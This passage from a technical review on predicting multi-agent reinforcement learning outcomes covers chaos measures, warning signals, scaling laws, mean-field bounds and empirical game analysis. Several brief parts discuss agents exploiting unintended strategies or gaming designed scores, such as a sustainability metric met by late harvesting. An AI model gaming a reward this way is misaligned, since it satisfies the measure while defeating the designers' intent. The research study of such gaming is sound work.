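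Researchers estimate the Lyapunov exponent, the growth rate of small differences, by finding two moments in the same run when the parameters were almost equal and measuring how quickly the paths separate afterwards. They also calculate a correlation dimension, which is near 0 if the parameters settle at a point and near 1 if they cycle around a loop. A fractional value above 1 suggests chaos.

The journal version gives these averages over eight seeds for deep Q-learners:

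| Game | Spread of the long-run distribution | Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.102 | about 0 | 0.438 |
| Matching Pennies | 2.351 | 0.039 | 1.154 |
| Stag hunt | 0.553 | about 0 | 0.628 |
| Chicken | 0.118 | about 0 | 0.760 |
| Simple Spread | 0.956 | about 0 | 0.441 |

In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way. Simple Spread is the larger environment, where three agents have to cover different landmarks without colliding.

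Matching Pennies clearly differs from the other games, but the measurements alone are not enough to tell whether its behaviour is chaotic or cyclic. Its positive exponent and fractional dimension above 1 point to chaos by the researchers' own criteria, yet they interpret the result as cycling. They may well be right, since random noise can also drive neighbouring paths apart. If the exponent of 0.039 reflected true chaos, a small forecasting error would grow tenfold about every 59 recorded steps, whereas a regular cycle would stay predictable for much longer.

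The results for the larger environment are less reliable. The preprint reports the same three figures (0.956, about 0 and 0.441) for a different game, Overcooked, in which two agents prepare meals together. It describes them as convergence to a fixed point, while the journal version describes them as a noisy cycle. Two games are very unlikely to produce the same figures to three decimal places, so at least one of the labels is probably wrong.

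The study's forecast comes from the replicator equation, which specifies how policies should move from any starting point in the four simple games. Agents that used a table of Q-values, and others that adjusted their policies directly, followed these directions when their learning rates were very small. Deep Q-learners sometimes moved against them, spiralling outwards in Matching Pennies and shifting towards aggression in Chicken. The exponents and recurrence plots helped to describe these departures afterwards. The journal version states that it offers no "formal predictive guarantees" about which long-run pattern an algorithm will produce.

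Rudd-Jones and colleagues also varied two settings in Matching Pennies. Learning settled when the agents had stopped exploring by the end of training, but cycled when a little exploration remained. Giving future rewards more weight reduced the cycling. A developer could use such results to guess what happens at settings between those tried, though the researchers did not test any such guesses. They also suggest, but have not tried, using the exponent as a training target, for instance by rewarding agents for keeping it negative.

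### Signs of an approaching change

Ecologists and climate scientists have a theory that a system should take longer to recover from small disturbances before a sudden shift, as its current stable state approaches the point where it disappears. They call this *critical slowing down*.

The stag hunt with forgetting shows the effect. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, nearly everyone hunts stag, and the memory loss $\alpha$ slowly increases. The population takes about 4 time units to recover halfway from a small disturbance at $\alpha = 0.2$, about 8 at 0.27, and about 26 at 0.278. At roughly 0.279, the stable state vanishes and the population switches to hunting hare. The share of stag hunters is still about 93% just before the switch, so watching only that share would give little warning.

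Slow recovery also affects measurements that don't require anyone to disturb the system. Suppose a deviation shrinks to a fraction $\phi$ of its size at each step, while random pushes with variance $\sigma^2$ keep arriving. The variance of the deviations is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\phi^2}$$

and the correlation between one step and the next, the *autocorrelation*, is $\phi$. As $\phi$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the variance rises from about $1.3\sigma^2$ to $50\sigma^2$. *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* (2016) describes slower recovery, rising variance and rising autocorrelation as possible warnings for communities in which cheaters can spread among cooperators.

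In equations that model learning agents, learning can slow down near a transition in behaviour. Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, studied two agents that face either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a stag hunt and can't always tell which. With perfect observation, both defect whenever they see a Prisoner's Dilemma. When both observe poorly enough, cooperating regardless of what they see becomes a stable outcome. Barfuss and Mann compared many levels of observation noise, with 100 starting policies at each, and found that learning takes distinctly longer to converge near the level where this outcome appears. This result could help someone who is mapping out settings to find a transition, but it doesn't establish that a single run would show a warning sign before its behaviour changed.

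A comparison between groups of language-model agents has a similar limitation. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated communities of 25 agents that needed daily resources to survive, and used prompts to alter the agents' values. The autocorrelation of the population size was 0.985 in the standard community, 0.993 and 0.989 in two versions more prone to collapse, and 0.958 in a more robust one. This order fits the theory, but Zhang and colleagues calculated the autocorrelations from runs whose outcomes they already knew. A population in steady decline also has a high autocorrelation because each day's number is close to the previous day's, so the measure may partly have detected collapses already in progress.

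Before some shifts, variance and autocorrelation fall instead of rising. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and colleagues, 2019) describes systems in which the range of states that lead back to the stable one shrinks while the pull towards it strengthens. The stronger pull lowers variance and autocorrelation, but the smaller range makes a random push more likely to carry the system out of that range. A forecaster who watched only for increases would think such a system was becoming safer.

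New strategies in self-play may give no warning of either kind. The theory applies when conditions change gradually and an existing state becomes less stable. Box surfing depended on seekers discovering a trick, and hiders' forts could have worked as well as ever until the seekers found it. Baker and colleagues' measurements of how far agents moved boxes and ramps help to date each stage, but they record a strategy only after agents have begun to use it.

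Warnings of a failing run are more common. In *RAGEN* (2025), a study of single language-model agents trained on multi-turn tasks, the average reward fell when the agents' reasoning collapsed into repetitive templates. The spread of rewards and the *entropy* of the output, a measure of how varied it is, often became unstable first. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, reports that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly deteriorates. It describes entropy as the most useful sign and recommends choosing alarm thresholds before the run.

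These signs indicate that something is going wrong, but they can't be used to predict which strategy will come next. Entropy can also fall when training is going well, as it did in *Territory Paint Wars*, where two agents compete to colour the squares of a grid. It fell there because the agents came to choose their actions more consistently.

The same game shows that a training log can look normal even when an agent has a serious problem. One agent won 73.5% of its games against a random opponent after 8,000 training games, but only 21.6% after 12,000. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout because the two had adapted to each other equally. In another run, which omitted the step that puts the agent's inputs on a common scale, the win rate in self-play reached 97 to 100%, but the final agent beat the random opponent only 12.6% of the time.

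The log became somewhat more informative when random opponents replaced the partner in a fifth of the training games. Over ten seeds, the win rate in training correlated at 0.47 with the win rate against a random opponent. With so few seeds, the 95% interval is about −0.2 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be zero. Both win rates were measured at the end of training. None of the MARL studies described here tested whether early logs predict later performance or strategies on new seeds.

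### Steering towards a chosen outcome

*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) proposes training agents towards a chosen social outcome instead of only studying what emerges. They tested this in the Harvest Game, where five agents collect apples. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so agents that pick an area clean leave less for everyone. Agents can also tag each other, which temporarily removes the tagged agent from the game.

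The method starts with a score for a whole episode, such as the total number of apples collected. A program compares pairs of episodes and notes which scored higher. A shared neural network, the *reward model*, then learns to assign a reward to each combination of observation and action, so that these rewards add up to more in the better episode. If the sums for episodes $x$ and $y$ are $s_x$ and $s_y$, the model's probability that $x$ is better is

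$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x}+e^{s_y}}$$

Sums of 12 and 10, for instance, give a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the model's predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the comparisons. The agents learn from the predicted rewards instead of the game's own. Each agent sees only its surroundings. Caftory and colleagues tried two versions, one that adds up the rewards of all the agents in an episode and one that compares the agents' individual records.

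With the ordinary reward of 1 point per apple, agents trained with PPO, a common method, picked the area bare and never recovered. With either version of the reward model, they learned to harvest sustainably. The version that added up all the agents' rewards had learned to give a smaller reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one surrounded by others. The comparison with PPO probably overstates the new method's advantage somewhat, because deep Q-learners also learned to avoid overharvesting with the ordinary reward, although they needed much more training.

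The researchers also tried scores for equality, for peace (the share of time agents spent in play rather than tagged out) and for sustainability (the average time in the episode at which agents collected apples). Adding one of these scores to the total harvest improved the outcome it measured without reducing the harvest. The evidence comes from one game, and the results with error bars come from five runs per condition. The agents were all alike, and a program judged the episodes without the errors that human judges would make.

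This approach can miss harmful side effects because it only covers outcomes that someone thought to measure. When Caftory and colleagues rewarded only the total harvest, equality steadily declined in the version that used individual records. They noticed the decline, and could then add equality to the score, because they were already measuring it.

A sensible measure can still give a high score to the wrong behaviour. A group that collected only a few apples, all in the last few steps, would get a very high sustainability score. Combining that score with the total harvest would stop this strategy from scoring well, but designers would first have to anticipate that agents might use it.

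## Extrapolation from small runs to large ones

Long training runs with many agents are expensive, so researchers want to predict their results from small ones. One kind of extrapolation is from small neural networks and simple games to larger networks and harder games. Most of the evidence for it comes from board games and concerns how well agents play. Another is from a few agents to many. It has a mathematical theory, whose guarantees depend heavily on how long the agents interact.

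### Elo ratings and power laws

In a single-agent task, one can simply plot the agent's reward against the amount of training. This doesn't work for self-play in a competitive game, because an agent wins about half of its games against a copy of itself however good it becomes. Researchers therefore use *Elo ratings*, which come from chess. Each player $i$ has a rating $r_i$, and the expected score of player $i$ against player $j$ (counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half) is

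$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

A lead of 120 points gives an expected score of about two thirds, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91. If we define the strength of a player with rating $r_i$ as $\gamma_i = 10^{r_i/400}$, that player's expected score against player $j$ is $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)$. A player twice as strong as the opponent therefore has an expected score of two thirds.

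In many experiments, strength follows a *power law*, $\gamma \propto X^{\alpha}$, where $X$ is the amount of computation or the number of adjustable parameters in the network. Each tenfold increase in $X$ then adds $400\alpha$ Elo points, so ratings plotted against $X$ on a logarithmic scale lie on a straight line. A forecaster can measure the slope in small runs and extend the line to larger ones. A fitted formula of this kind is called a *scaling law*.

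Elo ratings have two weaknesses that matter for forecasting. They rely on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more often. This is false in rock-paper-scissors, so the ratings are useless there. They also depend on which agents are in the pool. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the ratings of fixed agents could change significantly when other agents joined or left, which makes it risky to compare ratings from different papers.

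### Hex: from small boards to larger ones

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a board, and each tries to connect their own two sides. The rules work for any board size, so the game is convenient for studying how difficulty affects learning. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero to train about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In this algorithm, a neural network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations improves on them, and the network learns from the resulting self-play games.

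Jones varied the depth and width of the networks and the length of training, saved 2,800 snapshots, and played 1,024 games between each pair of snapshots for the same board. An existing program, MoHex, can play perfectly on boards of these sizes, and Jones set its rating to zero. For every board size, Jones then recorded the best rating that any agent had reached with a given amount of computation. Between random play and perfect play, these ratings roughly follow

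$$\text{Elo} = 510 \log_{10} C - 430\,b - 4400$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and $b$ is the length of the board's side. Adding one row and one column costs 430 points, and making up for the loss takes $10^{430/510}$, or about 7 times, as much computation. According to the formula, perfect play requires about $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ operations on the 8×8 board and $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ on the 9×9 board.

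Jones tested the method as a forecast by fitting the formula only to the smaller boards and using it to predict the results on larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and the error fell exponentially as more small boards were included in the fit. This was a little easier than forecasting in advance, because Jones had already run the larger boards and had tried several formulas before choosing this one. The result is still good evidence that small games can be used to predict how much computation a larger version of the same game will need.

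### Connect Four, Pentago and the limits of the line

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, looked for the same pattern in two other board games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into a vertical grid and try to get four in a row. In Pentago, they need five in a row and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. Players have up to 288 moves to choose from in Pentago, compared with 7 in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents with networks of many sizes, using six seeds for each setting.

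The exponents were almost the same in both games, despite the games' differences. When all agents trained for long enough, strength grew with the number of parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. An agent with ten times as many parameters as its opponent would score about 88%. For computation, the exponent was 0.55 in both games, provided that the network's size suited the amount of computation. An agent with ten times as much computation as its opponent would score about 78%.

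These two laws imply a third. If strength grows as $N^{0.88}$ with the number of parameters $N$, and as $C^{0.55}$ with computation, the best network size for a given budget should grow as

$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{0.55/0.88} \approx C^{0.62}$$

The sizes of the best agents in both games matched this prediction well.

The agreement does not extend to Hex, where Jones's slope corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3. With that exponent, a tenfold advantage in computation would give a score of about 95%. Neumann and Gros don't know why the exponents differ. The games are different, but Jones also varied the depth of the networks, which Neumann and Gros kept constant. A forecaster can therefore extend a line within one game with some confidence, but cannot assume that another game will have the same slope.

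The line for network size also fails to match AlphaGo Zero and the original AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi. Their networks were up to a hundred times smaller than the line predicts would be best for the computation used to train them. The small experiments alone can't show whether larger networks would have played better or whether the line from Connect Four and Pentago doesn't apply to harder games and other types of network.

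A trend line for ratings has to end at perfect play. In Connect Four, ratings stopped rising once agents came within about 10 points of a perfect player. Forecasters can allow for this limit if they know the rating of perfect play. A reversal is harder to anticipate. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained agents on checkers and the seed-capturing game Oware. Ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point, then fell as networks became larger. Oware agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so there was still room to improve.

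The cause seems to be that the largest networks got better at endings and worse at openings. The largest Oware network improved on opening positions early in training but later lost some of that improvement. Its gains in endings didn't make up for this, because the search can usually find the right move near the end of a game without much help from the network.

Neumann and Gros link the reversal to how often positions occur. In Connect Four and Pentago, players keep adding pieces, so the number of possible positions grows during the game and the most common ones come early. In checkers and Oware, players remove pieces until one side has none left, which leads many different games through the same few endings. The networks tend to learn common positions first. Larger networks have enough capacity to learn the endings too, but appear to forget openings as they do.

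If this is right, a forecaster could use a game's rules to judge, before any training, whether linear extrapolation is suitable. It would be unreliable for a game that usually narrows to a small set of endings. However, the explanation came after the results and rests on two games with a reversal and two without. It is also probably incomplete, because removing all late turns from the training data didn't solve the problem.

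*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained teams of cooperative agents on recorded data instead of through new trial and error. Their performance rose with network size up to a critical size, then levelled off. It levelled off at much smaller sizes in three easier environments than in a simulated warehouse. Someone who had tested only the easier environments would have concluded too early that larger networks were pointless.

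### A smooth curve can hide a change of strategy

In Jones's Hex experiment, the agents' Elo ratings rose smoothly with computation on every board. Jones had wondered beforehand whether ratings would jump when an agent had some key insight. But Elo only reflects who wins, so a smooth curve is not evidence that the agents' strategies also changed smoothly.

A toy model that Jones describes shows how little such a curve can reveal, because its players have no strategy and learn nothing but still produce a perfectly straight line. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two thirds of the time. The chance of winning is always proportional to the number of draws, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) expresses the same result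 as a gain of exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation.

Jones suggests that Hex agents might also be choosing from a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to their computation, but treats the resemblance as a possible coincidence. The match is inexact, since the fitted slope of 510 implies that an agent with twice the computation has an expected score of about 71%, while the pool explanation predicts 67%. In any case, the slope could not be used to identify any of the strategies in the pool.

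Agents can reach the same rating with different mixes of training and search. In Hex, an agent with ten times as much training as another could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search during a game. The agent with more training relies more on what its network has learned and less on looking ahead.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, observed a change of strategy in a single-agent experiment using two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. To calculate Elo ratings without opponents, they gave two agents the same version of a game and counted the one with the higher score as the winner. They fitted a line to the ratings from runs of up to $10^{17}$ operations and extended it to larger runs. The errors were equivalent to about 6 percentage points in the chance of winning with ten times as much computation, and about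 11 points with a hundred times as much, where the agents in both games were weaker than predicted. Extrapolating the average score worked much less well, especially in Craftax.

The change of strategy happened in smaller runs. A Craftax agent can earn rewards by fighting enemies on the first level or by finding the entrance to a dungeon below. After $10^{14}$ operations, agents fought well but rarely reached the dungeon. After $3 \times 10^{14}$, they had learned to enter it and had stopped fighting. The larger of two networks did better than the smaller one before this change, worse just after it, and better again at $10^{15}$ operations.

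Zheng and colleagues think the agents replaced one skill with another and so had little use for the larger network's extra capacity. The smaller network could train on more data with the same amount of compute. Their line for Elo begins at $10^{15}$ operations, after the change had finished, so someone who saw only the line could not tell that the agents had once preferred to fight. They conclude that there may be no single scaling law for all environments.

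Other limits of a small experiment can hide a strategy too, as the smaller batches did with ramp defence in hide-and-seek.

Neumann and Gros point out that if all the agents in a pool have learned similar habits, their ratings may be a poor guide to games against players with other strategies. They checked this in Connect Four by adding players of various strengths based on a program that solves the game, and the exponent hardly changed. The law for playing strength therefore seems sound in that game, but it predicts only how often a larger agent will win, not which moves it will use.

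### What small tabular experiments can settle

Some researchers simplify the agents as well as the game. A *tabular* agent stores a separate value for each state and action instead of using a neural network, which makes it easier to trace a result to the learning rule. Atif, Atif and colleagues used the chasing game on 5×5 and 8×8 grids to study when one can trust such experiments.

One large improvement on the small grid reversed on the larger one. The two predators in this study shared a table with a value for every combination of their actions. By default, each predator chose its own action by averaging over everything its partner might do. In the textbook version, both carried out the best joint action in the table. On the small grid, when the prey were faster and stamina was unlimited, the textbook version cut the average capture time by 42%, from 40.8 to 23.7 steps, and the improvement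 appeared in all ten seeds. On the larger grid, the same change made capture 6 to 15% slower in every setting, which more seeds on the small grid would not have revealed.

A likely reason is that the agents had too little experience of the larger grid. It has about 11.3 million possible states, roughly 40 times as many as the small one, but Atif and colleagues trained the agents for 200,000 episodes on each. The agents visited 92 to 99% of the states on the small grid and only 40 to 58% on the larger one. All values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so untried actions tended to have the highest values. On the larger grid, independent predators had never tried their top-rated action in 51 to 82% of their visits to a state, compared with 2 to 7% on the small grid. Many of these untried actions had equal values, which explains why the tie-breaking rule could determine which learning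 method won.

Trained agents beat random ones on both grids, so the usual check did not detect the problem. Atif and colleagues recommend also measuring how many states and joint actions the agents have tried, and using the same tie-breaking rule for every method. These steps would catch some misleading results, but they can't establish that a finding will hold for neural networks. Exact ties are rare in neural networks, so the effect of tie-breaking may disappear. Lack of experience with joint actions could still matter, though Atif and colleagues didn't test this.

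They also point out that two grid sizes are too few to show a trend. In Hex, Jones used seven board sizes and gave the agents more computation on larger boards, which probably helped the extrapolation. A small tabular study can disprove a general claim, such as the idea that learning joint actions always improves coordination. To support a claim about larger agents, researchers should at least repeat the experiment at several sizes and increase training with problem size.

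### From few agents to many

Adding agents can change a game more fundamentally than enlarging a network does, because each new agent is another learner that the others must adapt to. In some random games, adding players also makes chaos more likely.

Policies can transfer well to a slightly larger team. *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) copied a policy from a four-agent team that collects objects to every member of a five-agent team. Without further training, the new team earned only 3.6% less than a team that had trained with five members, even though that team had trained for longer.

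Larger extrapolations are riskier. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) studied a game in which agents can give up some reward to help others. After 30,000 steps of training on one type of network, the cooperation rate was 72.6% with 10 agents and 39.8% with 30. A straight line through these two results would give a negative rate for 60 agents, and a power law would give about 27%. The actual rate was 33.6%. Larger groups may also learn more slowly, in which case part of the decline would disappear with more training.

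For very large populations, researchers can use theory instead of fitting curves. The *mean-field approximation* replaces the individual agents with their average distribution. It requires agents to be interchangeable, meaning that they all face the same rules and that each agent's rewards and movements depend on how many others are in each state, not on which ones.

The idea relies on random differences averaging out. If $N$ drivers each choose one of two roads with probability one half, the share on the first road typically differs from 50% by $50/\sqrt{N}$ percentage points. That is 5 points for 100 drivers and half a point for 10,000. In an infinite population the difference vanishes. If $\mu_h(s)$ is the share of agents in state $s$ at step $h$, and everyone uses the policy $\pi$, the shares at the next step are exactly

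$$\mu_{h+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} \mu_h(s)\,\pi_h(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a, \mu_h)$$

A single agent cannot noticeably affect these shares, so it faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which the crowd follows a known path. A policy is a *mean-field equilibrium* if it is a best response to the path that results when everyone uses that policy.

Real populations are finite, so the equilibrium is useful only if it remains approximately correct for $N$ agents. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) explains that one can prove this directly, without first showing that the finite game has an exact equilibrium.

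### How the error depends on the length of the game

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, worked out how large the error can be. They measure it by the most that one agent could gain by changing its policy while the other $N-1$ agents keep using the mean-field equilibrium. Let $H$ be the number of steps in the game, and let $L$ limit how much a difference between two population distributions can grow in one step. Up to a constant, the error is then at most

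$$\frac{H^2}{\sqrt{N}} \cdot \frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

if $L$ is not 1, and $H^3/\sqrt{N}$ if it is.

When $L$ is at most 1, random differences in the population don't grow by themselves, and the approximation works well. Quadrupling the number of agents halves the limit on the error. Longer games need more agents, but the number rises at a manageable rate. With $L = 1$, doubling the number of steps requires 64 times as many agents for the same limit. When $L$ is 2, the second fraction is about a million for a game of 20 steps and doubles with each further step.

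The condition holds if the crowd affects only the agents' rewards and not how they move between states. For example, drivers in a traffic model might always reach the next junction after one step but receive a lower reward on a busy road. If the crowd also affects movement, the effect has to be weak enough that a small imbalance won't cause a larger one. The approximation may still be useful for short games that don't satisfy the condition.

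Some games do need exponentially many agents, so the growth is not just a weakness of the proof. Yardim and colleagues constructed a game with six states and two actions in which the population needs on the order of $2^H$ agents for a game of $H$ steps. With fewer, an agent can gain an amount proportional to the length of the game by abandoning the mean-field policy. Ignoring constants, a game of 20 steps needs about a million agents, and one of 30 steps about a billion. For 240 steps, the length of a hide-and-seek game, the number would be about $10^{72}$.

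In this game, half the agents start on the left and half on the right. At every second step, agents choose a side again, with probabilities that depend strongly on how many agents are already on each side. The mean-field equation predicts an equal split forever. In a finite population, chance soon creates a small majority, which attracts more agents and grows about fivefold every two steps.

With 10,000 agents, an initial imbalance of 1% would grow to 5%, then 25%, and soon every agent would be on the same side. A million agents would typically start with an imbalance of 0.1%, but this would delay the outcome by only about three steps. Adding agents therefore helps little, just as more precise measurements help little in forecasting a chaotic path.

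The finite game is still partly predictable. The agents gather on one side after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of $N$, and the proof suggests that another policy comes close to an equilibrium on average over a long game. A forecaster who relied on the mean-field equation alone would not expect a herd. Noticing the instability would let the forecaster predict that a herd would form, but not on which side.

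Similar limits apply to games with no fixed end in which later rewards count for less. If differences in the population don't grow, the error again falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$. If they do grow, Yardim and colleagues show that the error may fall only as $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At that rate, a thousand times as many agents would reduce the error by a factor of about 3 instead of 32 with $\gamma = 0.9$, and by only about 10% with $\gamma = 0.99$.

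Even when the mean-field approximation is accurate, its forecast may be hard to compute. Yardim and colleagues prove that finding a mean-field equilibrium is PPAD-complete in general, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. The problem is still PPAD-complete when the crowd affects only rewards, a case where the approximation is accurate. In games without a fixed end, even finding a stable distribution for a given policy can be as hard. Efficient methods exist under stronger assumptions, for instance when the crowd affects only rewards and agents earn less in crowded states.

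### Newer work on very large populations

Most MARL experiments have too few agents for these guarantees to be informative. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that benchmarks typically have between 2 and 25 agents, and that with so few, the bound on the error is about as large as the whole range of payoffs. The approximation may still work for such groups, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. The population equations of Geng and colleagues fitted their simulations of 100 agents well, but that result is for one game and one learning rule.

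For larger populations, newer bounds mostly state more precisely when the good case holds. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an error of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ in the value of a policy when constants such as the discount factor stay fixed. It also covers shocks that affect all agents at once, such as a storm that slows every driver. These don't average out, so even an infinite population can have a random future. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a method for thousands of agents that learn from recorded data, separates the error in the learned policy from the error due to the finite population. Its proof assumes a bound on how much differences build up over time, so it doesn't rule out the exponential worst case.

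The distribution itself can also be too large to learn. In *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026) consider a network in which goods travel from 5 origins to 5 destinations. Each of the 25 origin-destination pairs has 16 routes, so a full description of the traffic has 400 numbers. But traffic affects a route's cost only through the loads on the network's 56 links, so those 56 numbers are enough to predict the cost.

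Makkar and colleagues trained a neural network to find a useful summary without telling it which links each route used. In the largest test, it learned from 200,000 records, each with a sample of 1,024 agents. It predicted rewards more accurately than a network of the same size that received all 400 shares, and the policies based on its predictions were closer to equilibrium. The 400 shares contained more information, but each was a noisy estimate, and the network that received them had to discover the structure by itself. Makkar and colleagues accept that a different design or more training could change this comparison.

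A more general algorithm provably gets closer to an equilibrium as it receives more records and larger samples, and this guarantee does not depend explicitly on the number of states. The proof assumes that the correct model is among the candidates the algorithm considers. It also assumes that the data are good enough to evaluate some policy close to equilibrium and at least one good response to it. The full algorithm is too slow to run, so the experiment tested only the learned summary.

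The routing game lasts a single step, so small errors have no time to grow, and it offers no evidence about the long games in which the mean-field approximation can fail. Makkar and colleagues prove that longer games also make the summary less informative. Two populations with the same summary now can behave differently later, so a forecaster may need to predict the summary's whole future path to know what an action is worth.

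## Simulated tournaments between known strategies

Once some policies exist, a forecaster can run them against each other in a simulator and work out which ones are likely to persist. The simulator produces the payoffs, so nobody has to write down those or the transition probabilities. This method, *empirical game-theoretic analysis*, began around 2000 with studies of automated bidding and pricing. Its main weakness is that it covers only the strategies entered in the tournament.

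### From a tournament to a forecast

The forecaster collects a set of policies, simulates every combination of them many times, and enters the average payoffs in a table called the *empirical game*. The table treats each policy as a single action, so even a game with an astronomical number of positions can be reduced to ten rows and ten columns. The forecaster then solves the table, usually by finding a Nash equilibrium. If people or learning algorithms keep switching to the policy with the highest payoff, the policies used in the equilibrium should persist and the others should disappear.

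Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, work through an example with three bidders and three auctions held one after another. Each bidder always offers 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item would add to the value of its winnings so far. A low offer wins less often but leaves more profit. They simulated every distinct combination 10,000 times, with these average payoffs for one bidder:

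| Own offer | Others: 30%, 30% | 30%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 30%, 70% | 50%, 70% | 70%, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51.5 | 44.7 | 36.9 | 39.8 | 32.0 | 28.0 |
| 50% | 44.2 | 40.9 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 33.3 | 29.9 |
| 70% | 28.9 | 27.0 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 23.9 | 22.0 |

Offering 70% always earns the least, so that strategy should disappear first. Once it is gone, offering 30% is better than offering 50% whatever the others do. The forecast is therefore that all three bidders will offer 30%.

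This forecast doesn't carry over to a larger auction. With five bidders, a bidder who offers 50% while the other four offer 30% earns 39.2, compared with 37.6 for also offering 30%. Since 30% is the lowest offer in the table, the forecaster can't tell whether 20% would have been better still.

The bidders are interchangeable, so ten combinations were enough to fill all 27 entries of the full table. With many players, there are still too many combinations to simulate. Five strategies and 216 traders, for example, give about 95 million. Analysts therefore often approximate a large market by a game with a few players. Wellman and colleagues cite a study that approximated markets of up to 216 traders with four- or six-player games and found that the error was small compared with the ordinary variability of the models.

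Designers can also use empirical games to test a rule change. In the first year of a trading competition for software agents, the agents bought far too many computer parts. Researchers solved an empirical game for each of several storage costs to see whether a higher cost would stop this. Purchases fell as the cost rose, but no cost the researchers considered reasonable was high enough to stop the overbuying.

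*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) built payoff tables for pretrained pricing strategies by simulating each pair from many starting states. A payoff table leaves out the order of moves and what players know when they move. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) keeps this information by storing the empirical game as a tree, so analysts can use stricter definitions of equilibrium.

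### How many games a payoff table needs

Each entry is an average over a limited number of games, so it contains some error. Suppose payoffs span a range of $c$ and the table has $K$ entries. For every entry to be within $\epsilon$ of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to simulate each combination

$$m \ge \frac{c^2}{2\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}$$

times. With ten policies in a two-player game, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a 95% guarantee, an error of 0.05 requires about 1,660 games per combination. An error of 0.01 requires about 41,500. With a thousand policies, an error of 0.05 takes only about 3,500 games per combination, but there are roughly 10,000 times as many combinations.

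*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) proves that if every estimated payoff in the table is within $\epsilon$ of its true value, then in an equilibrium of the estimated table, no player could increase their true payoff by more than $2\epsilon$ by switching to another strategy in the table. The factor of two arises because the estimate for the player's current strategy may be too high by $\epsilon$ while the estimate for the alternative is too low by $\epsilon$.

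Bounds that take the variance of the payoffs into account can require far fewer games. However, *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) notes that even when the variance is known, the number of games must grow as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times as many games. This takes a lot of computation if the simulator is slow. One simulation of the trading competition took seven hours of processor time, so 1,660 simulations of a single combination would take more than 11,000 hours. Correcting for luck in consumer demand reduced the number of simulations needed by up to half.

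The guarantees can be very loose. In a small auction with two bidders and two strategies, Wellman and colleagues simulated each combination only 20 times. The bound guaranteed only that the payoffs were within about 5.6 of their true values, but in the equilibrium they found, a bidder could actually gain only 0.01 by switching strategies. They also estimated this gain by repeatedly resampling the simulated payoffs, and got an average of 0.24 and a 95% limit of 0.72. Resampling is therefore a useful way to check whether a forecast needs more simulations.

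Even when a payoff table is accurate, small errors in it can create or remove equilibria. In the auction with three bidders, if two offer 50%, the third earns 36.9 by offering 30% and 36.8 by offering 50%. If individual payoffs have a standard deviation of 10, an average over 10,000 games has a standard error of 0.1, so the true order could easily be the reverse. Everyone offering 50% would then be a second equilibrium, in which each bidder earns 36.8 instead of the 51.5 they earn in the first. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) makes the general point that, for this reason, an accurate payoff table is not enough to estimate how well players do in the worst equilibrium.

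### When a correct table gives a wrong forecast

More simulations don't help if an important strategy is missing. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the only equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. The forecast is that all three will persist. Now suppose someone discovers a fourth strategy that beats rock and paper but loses to scissors:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Newcomer |
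|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
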